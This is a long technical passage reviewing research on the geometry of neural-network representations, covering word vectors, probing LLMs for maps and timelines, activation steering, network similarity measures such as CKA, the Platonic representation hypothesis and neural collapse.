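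Karkada and colleagues filled in a table of scores for the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between the states' centres. The table's strongest eigenvectors varied slowly across the map. The strongest components of the word vectors, of Gemma 2 2B's representations and of those from a model that represents whole texts varied in much the same way. The team judged the match largely by comparing plots.

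Some deviations from the predicted shapes also reflect the text. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so many articles about them. Among the word vectors, May sits off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, this distortion fades once the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. Other patterns come from how the model reads text. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so 1735 and 1835 get similar activations. Its strongest component for the states mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and the team left it out of the plots.

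The theory has gaps even for word vectors. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the table of scores has no negative eigenvalues, but Wikipedia's table has about as many negative as positive ones. The predicted relative sizes of the waves were correct, but their predicted absolute scale was usually wrong. There is no proof for language models, and the only evidence is the resemblance.

### Erasing the months' own statistics

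Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months by setting every score between two months to 0, the value for words that appear together only as often as chance predicts. They describe this in their abstract as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table of scores and deleted no text. They then computed vectors of 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors were close to the original scores.

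Other words preserved the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near December than near August, and "beach" more often near August than near December. December and January both occur near winter words, so their vectors are similar even if the score between the two months is set to 0. Adding ten seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block of scores between months always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. The erasure therefore has little effect in a large vocabulary.

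Karkada and colleagues compare this to a 2020 experiment in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed all sentences containing a pair of the words in the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen". Word vectors could still complete the analogy. The circle of months therefore reflects the seasonality of Wikipedia's vocabulary as a whole rather than any small set of sentences.

### Chords and stars

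In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument from calendars and maps to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of moves that leave every association score unchanged, such as shifting all months forward by two. They prove that these moves determine which wave-like functions can appear in the word vectors, and the text again determines only how strong each function is.

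Storan and colleagues tested this on 371 chorales by Bach, treating chords as words. The 24 major and minor chords can be transposed, which shifts every chord by the same number of semitones, or inverted, which mirrors them and swaps major and minor. When the researchers averaged the scores over all these moves, the averages still accounted for 82% of the variation in the original table, so the symmetry held approximately.

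The strongest pair of waves turns by 5/12 of a circle for each semitone. A fifth, the step from C to G, is seven semitones, so it corresponds to a turn of 35/12 of a circle, or three full circles less one twelfth. Chords a fifth apart therefore land next to each other, in the arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the actual ones. In ChordBERT, a small network trained on chord sequences, the similarity was 0.91. The ChordBERT test is weaker because Storan and colleagues derived the prediction from the network's own activations instead of from counts of chords.

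Storan and colleagues' other new case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in 2026 that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and asked why. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts that the models' representations follow functions called spherical harmonics, the counterpart of waves on a sphere. The simplest three reproduce the sphere, and more complex ones add finer variation. Storan and colleagues found the harmonics in this order in five of the seven models they examined.

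They also looked for the pattern in text. Of 24 astronomy books, they kept the four, totalling 131,000 words, in which the association between objects tracked their positions in the sky. Word vectors from these books had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 when the objects' names were shuffled. For the language model Mistral Large 2, the figures were 0.92 and 0.12. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long as the four books did not show the pattern, because most of the objects' names have other meanings there. In simulations, the word vectors reached the language model's level with about 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text.

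The books were chosen by how well they matched the sky, which favoured a positive result but did not guarantee a sphere. Nobody has shown that texts of this kind produced the shapes in the language models. Storan and colleagues also note that most families of words probably have no such symmetry.

### The dispute over maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted the map in the activations more boldly. They concluded that their evidence supported the view that language models learn representations that reflect the real world, rather than only a large collection of superficial statistics.

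Gurnee and Tegmark collected names of places and of things with known dates, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models, and trained linear probes to predict the location or date from the activations at the name's last token. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On names not used in training, R² ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 for the places, depending on model size, and from 0.79 to 0.84 for the figures' years of death.

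The two researchers raised an objection to their own result. If the model had one direction for each country and no other information about location, a probe could put a weight of 46 on the direction for France and 40 on the one for Spain. It would then place every French town at latitude 46 and every Spanish town at latitude 40. The map would look good, but the layout of the countries would come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

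To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place in that country, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the place's true position than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would give a share of 0.5. For the smallest Llama-2 model, the average share rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned something like coordinates, and acknowledged that groupings other than countries could still explain it.

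#### Static word vectors as a control

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the probing with static word vectors in place of activations. For a name like "Lake Victoria", the probe's input was the average of the two words' vectors, so no network processed the name. This control serves the same purpose as a random-network control.

The static vectors reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for places and 0.42–0.57 for years of death. Averaged word vectors can therefore achieve more than half of Llama-2's score on places. To see what the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were close to the names of places further east or west. British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt" were associated with the east, and American universities such as Purdue and UCLA with the west. A probe can use such words to estimate longitude, but they reflect who writes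 about a place as well as where it is.

He then found that Llama-2's remaining advantage over static vectors came mostly from identifying the right country or century. A high R² is possible without any order within countries or centuries. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. For years of death, predicting from the century alone gives 1.00 after rounding. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static vectors. Within centuries, no correlation exceeded 0.12.

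Ambiguous names also limit averaged word vectors, since "Victoria" may be a queen, a lake or a city. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which computes a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The table compares the methods on the places and figures that have an article vector.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
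|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors close most of the gap in R², matching Pythia-2.8B on places and coming very close to Llama-2-7B on years of death. But Pythia's median error on places is half as large as theirs, so it is more precise despite the equal R². The comparison also favours the entity vectors, because a language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. Wikipedia also supplied both the text used to make the entity vectors and the list of places. Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as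 proof that fixed word associations can support such scores, not as a fair competitor to the language models.

#### How coarse is the map?

Barenholtz's own results suggest that Llama-2's activations also contain information about location within countries. He removed everything from the activations that could be predicted from a list of countries, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with the true latitudes at 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the original probe, which had to fit the whole world and apparently used little of this information. When he also removed the part shared with static vectors, the correlation fell only to 0.46.

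Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for places within the United States, which Barenholtz did not test, and reached an R² between 0.80 and 0.86. This could again reflect coarse sorting, this time by state. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found that linear functions of Llama-2-7B's activations could approximately pick out many individual states. For places in New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark's R² was only 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest.

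Barenholtz ran a harder test by leaving a whole continent out of the probe's training data. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average position of the places. Without the Americas in its training data, the probe on Llama-2-7B misplaced American places by a median of about 150 degrees of longitude. This need not conflict with the earlier test on countries, because a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, while a missing continent makes the probe extrapolate much further. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, the probe on Llama-2-7B still had an R² of 0.19, while the one on GloVe fell to −0.11. This is weak evidence that Llama-2-7B has a timeline beyond what static vectors provide.

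Barenholtz argues that successful probing of new names cannot show that language models have a model of the world, because word associations can produce the same success. He does not claim that they lack one. Karkada's result also makes the distinction between text statistics and the real world less sharp. People tend to write about neighbouring places together, so the table of word associations already contains a rough map. A viewer can therefore learn some geography from a plot of activations, but only the geography reflected in how people wrote the texts.

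#### Pain and emotion

The same control applies to claims about inner states. In 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues reported that the activations of 25 language models separate sentences about pain from similar sentences about other things. Barenholtz measured this separation as the probability that a pain sentence scores higher than one of the others, where chance is 0.5. Static vectors reached 0.85–0.88 and the language models 0.91–1.00. However, static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66–0.71), while all the language models could make this distinction.

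Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had probed for emotions using stories written by a language model that was told not to name the emotion. Barenholtz did not have these stories, so he used others generated from the same instructions. Static vectors distinguished each of twelve emotions from the rest with scores of 0.84–0.88. A story about grief written without the word "grief" still contains words like "funeral" and "tears", and the vectors for those words are enough for much of the task.

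### Changing the activations

To test whether a language model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations, as with latents. Gurnee and Tegmark found one unit in Llama-2-7B whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" and held the unit at a range of fixed values. This alone could change the digit that the model predicted next, although they tried it on only one song, one film and one book.

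Modell carried out a much larger test on the same model. An ordinary probe predicts the year z. His probe looks for any smooth function of the year, f(z), that a weighted sum of the activations can predict, and then for the direction u in which the activations move as f(z) changes. Three such functions define a curve through activation space,

φ(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + u_3 f_3(z)

with one point for each year. To steer the model towards the year z, he added 100 φ(z) to the activations at the last token of a title and asked for the release date. He repeated this for 1,400 works, at each of 32 layers and for target years from 1950 to 2020.

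Steering made the model more likely to answer with a year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. Steering was only partly successful, and it worked better for some target years than others. Except with targets in the 1950s, the model was about as likely to answer with a year as it was without steering, so steering changed its answers without disabling it.

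These experiments show that the curve of years affects what the model writes, but not where the curve came from. A curve inherited from word associations could have the same effect, and a language model may well be using a timeline it built from them. Barenholtz suggests testing for this with cases where the word associations conflict with the facts described. For instance, a story might place a pub with an Irish name in Osaka. The name's associations would suggest Ireland, so if a probe trained on other places put the pub in Japan, the model must have combined the name with the rest of the story.

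### Belief states of a known source

Nobody can write down the process that produces real text, but with artificial data, researchers can choose the process and calculate what a perfect predictor would need to track. Suppose a source has two hidden settings, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in setting A and 0.2 in setting B, and otherwise prints a 0. After each symbol, it stays in the same setting with probability 0.9.

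An observer who knows these rules but cannot see the setting starts with a probability of 0.5 for A. A 1 raises this to 0.8. The source may then switch, which lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next symbol is also a 1, the probability becomes

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92

and if it is a 0, the probability drops to 0.42. The observer's current probabilities for the hidden settings are called a belief state. With two settings, all belief states lie on a line. With three, each is a point in a triangle, and the rules of the source determine which points a sequence of symbols can reach.

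In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) compared such points with the activations of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol from a known source and found that a linear map of the activations matched the arrangement of the belief states.

A belief state generally depends on the order of all the symbols so far, and a table of word pairs does not record that order. Activations can therefore reflect structure in the data beyond the pair statistics in Karkada's theory. However, researchers need to know the hidden settings to make this comparison, because they have to calculate the belief states before fitting the linear map.

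## Do different networks give the same picture of the same data?

With artificial data, researchers can check activations against the known source. They can't do this with real photographs and texts, so they often compare networks with one another instead. If networks with different designs and training arrange the same inputs alike, the arrangement seems to belong to the inputs, because in f(X) only f has changed. Similarly, in Olah's telescope analogy, a mark that appears in telescopes of every make is probably a star rather than a scratch on one lens.

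This reasoning depends on a score that is high only when two arrangements match. It also assumes that the networks have only their inputs in common, because networks built in the same way may share the same flaws.

### Measuring agreement

Swapping two units or rotating a network's whole representation changes the vectors but not how the inputs are arranged, so comparing two networks unit by unit doesn't work. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah instead compared the distances between all pairs of inputs, which neither change affects. He wrote out each network's table of distances as one long vector and used t-SNE to map these vectors, with one point per network. Geoffrey Hinton named the method meta-SNE. Nearby points on the map represent networks that treat largely the same inputs as similar. Olah suggested watching a network's point move during training to see whether it approached the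 points of successful networks.

Other methods give a single score for each pair of networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates the distances in one network with those in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. If h_i is the activation vector for input i and m is the average vector, the first network gets a table with the entries K_ij = (h_i − m) · (h_j − m). The second network gets a table L in the same way, and

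CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each written out as one long vector. A third measure lists the k nearest neighbours of each input in each network and averages the share that the two lists have in common.

Suppose three networks have one unit each, and the inputs are photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck. The table gives their activations and compares each network with network A, using rank correlation for RSA and one nearest neighbour per photograph.

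| Network | Cat | Dog | Truck | RSA | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the averages gives (−2, −1, 3) for A and (−4, 1, 3) for C. With one unit per network, CKA is the square of the sum of the products, 16² = 256, divided by 14 × 26 = 364, which is 0.70. In C, the dog is nearer to the truck than to the cat, so one of the three nearest neighbours differs from A's. Two networks can also have the same nearest neighbours but different relative distances. B has the same neighbours as A, but the dog is four times as far from the truck as from the cat in A, and less than twice as far in B.

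### Inputs that were alike to begin with

Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so a layer of weighted sums will usually give them similar activations, whatever its weights are. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can make unrelated networks look alike. It compared the first layers of image classifiers by measuring CKA on 20 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. A network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. Two random networks, made by adding large random noise to every weight of the trained network, separately for each copy, had a CKA of 0.99.

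To correct for this, Cui and colleagues compute a third table, K⁰, from the pixels, and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table:

K′ = K − αK⁰

As in ordinary regression, α is the number that makes the remaining entries smallest. Suppose that three pairs of photographs have pixel similarities of 4, 2 and 0. One network gives them similarities of 9, 2 and 1, and another gives 7, 6 and 1. These two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.88, but only because both track the pixel similarities. In both cases α is 2, and subtracting α times the pixel similarities (8, 4 and 0) leaves (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of −0.67.

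After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the two random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. The trained pair scored higher, as one would expect. The random networks may still score 0.43 partly because they have the same architecture and the researchers made both from the same trained weights.

The correction helps most in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many were significantly more similar to it than random networks are to one another. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 met this test with the corrected score, while none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. In the last two blocks, none did with either score. The researchers suggest that the later layers really do differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show different kinds of objects. They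 also acknowledge that the pixels' influence may no longer be simply additive in deep layers, in which case subtraction cannot remove it.

Cui and colleagues wanted to compare networks, so the similarity of the inputs was a nuisance to them. But that similarity is also a fact about the photographs, and the random networks reflected it correctly. Anyone could have found it by comparing pixels, though. Agreement between networks is more interesting when it concerns an arrangement that the raw inputs don't already show.

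### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". An image and its caption are both products of the same events in the world, so a network that models images well and one that models text well should both approach a description of those events and end up with similar arrangements. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. The training data correspond to the shadows.

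In one test, Huh and colleagues ran photographs of places through 78 image models and compared which photographs each model placed nearest to each other. When they grouped the models by performance on a range of other visual tasks, the better models agreed more with one another than the weaker ones did. The most capable models also lay close together on a UMAP map of the 78 models, which is much like Olah's meta-SNE. Pixel similarity between photographs alone can't explain this trend, because the weaker models received the same photographs.

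Another test compared image models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. The image model received the images and the language model received the captions. The researchers then checked whether images that were neighbours in the image model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the image models. Language models that matched an image model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

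This result is the most direct evidence about the data, because pixels and letters have little in common except what they represent. But it doesn't rule out superficial links. For instance, captions of maps probably share certain words, and maps also look alike.

Huh and colleagues also point to a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who connected the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. The combined network still worked well when one classifier had been trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. Different collections of photographs can therefore lead to compatible representations, especially in the early layers, which were the easiest to exchange.

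### Scores that rise with the size of the network

More capable networks are usually larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed this effect. In a layer with many more units than there are inputs, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another. The tables K and L then both have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so CKA is high even if the two networks are unrelated.

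Shared neighbours hardly have this problem. For unrelated representations, the expected score is k/(n − 1), whatever the number of units. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%. (With one neighbour and three inputs, it is 50%, so the 0.67 for network C above is hardly better than chance.)

Depth raises scores as well. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs of layers, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600, so the deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck.

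Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. Only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed a threshold c. If s is the score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

max( (s − c) / (1 − c), 0 )

With a threshold of 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and anything up to 0.4 becomes 0.

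Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of image and language models with 1,024 images and 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. The researchers therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

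Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues had seen only a very weak trend with CKA. The original evidence rested mainly on neighbours, so the new result takes away less of it than it may seem to. Gröger and colleagues also note that similarity has no true scale to check against, so the calibrated scores show a lack of evidence for global convergence but don't disprove it.

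Shuffling does not solve the problem that Cui and colleagues found. When two networks receive the same photographs, shuffling destroys the similarity that comes from the pixels along with any other similarity, so two random networks that merely preserve the pixels would still score well above the shuffled baseline. A researcher who compares two image models needs both corrections.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

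*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour measure is local and doesn't use exact distances, while CKA is global and does. Either difference could explain why the trend disappears with CKA.

To separate the two, they added a global measure that ignores distances. It compares the two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that the trees have in common. In the example with three photographs, networks A and C both link the cat to the dog and the dog to the truck, so their score is 1, even though the dog's nearest neighbour differs between them.

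For the same 204 pairs of models, shared neighbours and shared links were both significantly above chance after calibration, and both generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the two measures overlap, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. This may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97.

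They then made both measures depend on distance. Each shared link between inputs i and j received the weight

w_ij = exp( −|log D_ij − log E_ij| / τ )

where D_ij and E_ij are its lengths in the two networks, after scaling. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average local score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these settings, and the global score fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

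The formula guarantees some drop of this kind. The figures are roughly what one would get if the lengths of shared links differed by 10–20%. Even a difference that small may not mean much agreement, because most distances are similar anyway in many dimensions. It is more informative that agreement rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter, at both the local and the global scale. Larger models agreed more on which inputs go together, but there was much less sign that they agreed more on distances.

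A group that appears in the t-SNE or UMAP maps of several networks may reflect a real grouping of the inputs. But the distance between two groups may differ from one network to another, even before t-SNE or UMAP distorts it.

### Agreement holds for the inputs compared

Two networks' representations may match on one distribution of inputs and differ on another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis and concludes that any claim of convergence applies only to the inputs that researchers compared. For example, if one network outputs x and another outputs max(0, x), they agree on all positive inputs, but on −1 and −2 the first gives two different outputs while the second gives 0 both times. A researcher with only positive inputs would conclude that the networks are the same. Similarly, agreement on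 images from Wikipedia is weak evidence that two networks would agree on X-rays.

Yao and colleagues add that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences count. If any linear map is allowed, and a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, almost any arrangement of the inputs can be turned into almost any other, so agreement is trivial. If distances must match exactly, models of different sizes generally won't meet this standard. The usual measures ignore rotation and overall scale, which puts them between these two standards, but researchers seldom defend this choice.

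Networks can also agree more about some items in a collection than about others. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models that represent whole texts, using common English words as inputs. The models agreed more on the neighbours of frequent words than on those of rare ones. The difference was consistent with ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If a word occurs 100 times as often, the error in its position should be about a tenth as large. Networks may therefore disagree about a rare word only because they had few examples of it in training.

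### Why networks might agree

Bangachev and colleagues trace the agreement to the attributes of the inputs. In their model, a network represents an input as the sum of one direction for each of its attributes, plus noise. A lemon might have the attributes "yellow", "fruit" and "sour", and a banana "yellow" and "fruit". An input has the same attributes in every network, but each network has its own directions and gives the attributes different strengths. When the noise is small and the directions are nearly at right angles, the number of shared attributes largely determines which inputs are neighbours, while distances also depend on the strengths. This would explain why networks agree on neighbours more than on distances.

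In a test of this idea with sparse autoencoders, the latents typically agreed more across models than the activations did. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because latents partly depend on the random seed and can look meaningful even in untrained networks.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer another explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so networks that solve it are bound to be similar. They prove versions of this for idealised networks. One theorem defines a task's difficulty as the number of nonlinear units a layer must use to solve it. Suppose that a linear map plus a constant turns one network's representation into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Then, under some further conditions, at least the required number of units in the earlier layer have an exact counterpart in the other network. If that layer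 has 100 units and the task needs 80, at least 80 have a counterpart. A second set of theorems shows that, in networks with no units to spare, agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the earlier ones.

Real networks rarely meet such conditions exactly, though Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. If they are right, two classifiers trained on the same ten digit labels may represent the data similarly because people chose those ten labels, and a grouping that isn't needed to predict the labels might not appear in either. Huh and colleagues also appeal to tasks, but in support of their hypothesis. They argue that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for networks trained on many tasks, and those should capture what the tasks have in common.

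Networks may also agree because they learned from the same or similar data. The months form a circle in several language models, but these models learned from texts with the same seasonal vocabulary, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the calendar. Image and language models learn from different kinds of data, but both kinds reflect people's choices about what to photograph or write about.

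### From agreement to reality

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come closer and closer to the truth. But they add that networks with different sources of information may never reach identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that networks become more alike, but object to inferring a single underlying reality from this. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental representation. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is present, but also when a horse stands in poor light. The state's correlation with its causes doesn't determine whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right.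 Comparing two networks doesn't settle the question, because both may respond to the horse in the same way, and a similarity score counts a shared mistake as agreement.

Many philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state represents dogs if its function is to guide behaviour towards dogs, whether that function arose through evolution or learning. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers would have to study how later parts of a network use a representation before they could say what it represents. Until then, they argue, the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They allow that the hypothesis can be read more modestly, as saying that networks converge only on a shared statistical model of their observations. The evidence on neighbours supports that reading better than the one about reality itself.

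### What agreement shows about the data

If several networks place the same 50 photographs close together, the group is unlikely to be an accident of one network's starting weights. If the networks also differ in architecture, the group is unlikely to come from the design of any one of them. Any further conclusion depends on what else the networks share. If the raw pixels or untrained networks already group the photographs, the group is in the dataset, but training wasn't needed to find it. If all the networks learned the same labels, the group may reflect those labels. The best evidence comes from networks trained on different tasks and different data, particularly when one of them received only captions. Agreement between such networks suggests that the photographs share a subject, which should be clear from looking at them.

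Disagreement between networks is weaker evidence than agreement, because a group that appears in only one network may still reflect a real difference in the data. A network can separate two inputs only if they differ. For example, the dark and light digits in the house-number photographs no longer formed separate clumps once the networks received only edges, but the photographs still differed.

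## What in the data does a picture of a representation leave out?

A picture of a representation can fail to show a difference between two inputs for three reasons. First, the network may discard the difference. The edge filter (−1, 1), for example, discards overall brightness, and no later layer can restore it. Second, the network may keep the difference but change its activations only slightly in response, so that larger differences hide it. Third, the activations may allow an input property to be recovered exactly, but only through a calculation that no plot carries out. The plot looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other tests.

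### Neural collapse

Training can continue after a classifier labels every training image correctly, because the loss also depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct labels. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in three types of network on seven image collections, including MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. In the last hidden layer, the activation vectors of training images with the same label moved ever closer to their average. The three researchers named this neural collapse and measured it by

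Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the vectors around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and C is the number of classes. ⁺ marks a matrix version of division, and Tr adds up the diagonal. For a layer with one unit, the measure is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, then divided by C. If one class has the activations 0 and 2 and another has 0 and −2, both variances are 1 and the measure is 0.5. If training moves the activations to 0.9 and 1.1 for one class and −0.9 and −1.1 for the other, the measure falls to 0.005.

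The class averages also spread out evenly. They approach equal distances from the overall average, and the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from that average, approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. The angle approaches 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Every class is then equally far from every other, so a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks would place the cats as far from the dogs as from the trucks. A map of such a layer shows one tight group per label, and any uneven distances between the groups come from flattening the space and don't reflect differences between the images.

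Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the usual theories of neural collapse leave out the images. These theories treat each image's last-layer vector as a free variable that training can place anywhere, and derive the collapse from the loss alone. If these theories were complete, the last layer would contain no information about the data except the labels.

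However, Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images, and the variation within classes shrank without reaching zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 network failed to collapse on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In some of its experiments, more collapse on the training images went with worse results on new ones. Another team did find collapse on test images, so the evidence is mixed. Training images may form neater groups than new images would, so anyone reading a map of a classifier's last layer needs to know which images it shows.

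### Finer classes inside a collapsed one

Yang and colleagues tested whether the images still affect the last layer by giving a network labels that did not match them. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. On a PCA plot of the last layer, the training images formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But when they applied t-SNE to each cluster separately, the cluster split into two groups that matched the original classes.

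To measure how much information about the original classes remained, the researchers used a standard clustering program to split each of the five clusters in two on its t-SNE map. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting groups from the network's activations. On CIFAR-10's test images, it identified the original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The network's activations therefore still distinguished airplanes from dogs, although its training labels did not.

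Clustering the coordinates of a t-SNE map is normally unwise, but here t-SNE's tendency to enlarge faint differences was useful, and the researchers could check the result against the true classes. The procedure depended on knowing that each label covered two classes, and the researchers used the true labels to match each group to a class. Someone exploring an unfamiliar dataset would have neither the number of classes under each label nor the true labels.

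The images affected the activations before the labels did. Partway through training, the activations formed ten clusters, which later merged into five. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues split each class into two at random and trained on the resulting 20 labels. Ten clusters again formed first, and then 20. The split from ten to 20 corresponded to nothing in the photographs, so a map of the training images at that stage would show twice as many groups as there were kinds of object. The two halves of a class did stay closer to each other than to other classes.

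How much fine structure survives depends on the images and on the network. Yang and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 official groups of similar things. When they trained a network on the 20 group labels, its last layer mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses and trains, and it mixed crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the classes at random instead, the classes within a group separated much better. On the merged version of CIFAR-10, the fine structure survived 1,000 passes through the data in a ResNet-18 but did not appear in VGG-type networks. A single tight cluster may therefore contain several kinds of input, and mapping that cluster separately is an easy way to check.

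### An easy property and a hard one

A network may give an input property little variance for reasons other than the labels. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of the same input, a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Changing any one of those four reverses the answer, so no weighted sum of the entries can give the answer. The two properties were independent, each had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

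The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each property by the share of its variance that the property explains:

R² = 1 − Σ_i ‖h_i − ĥ_i‖² / Σ_i ‖h_i − m‖²

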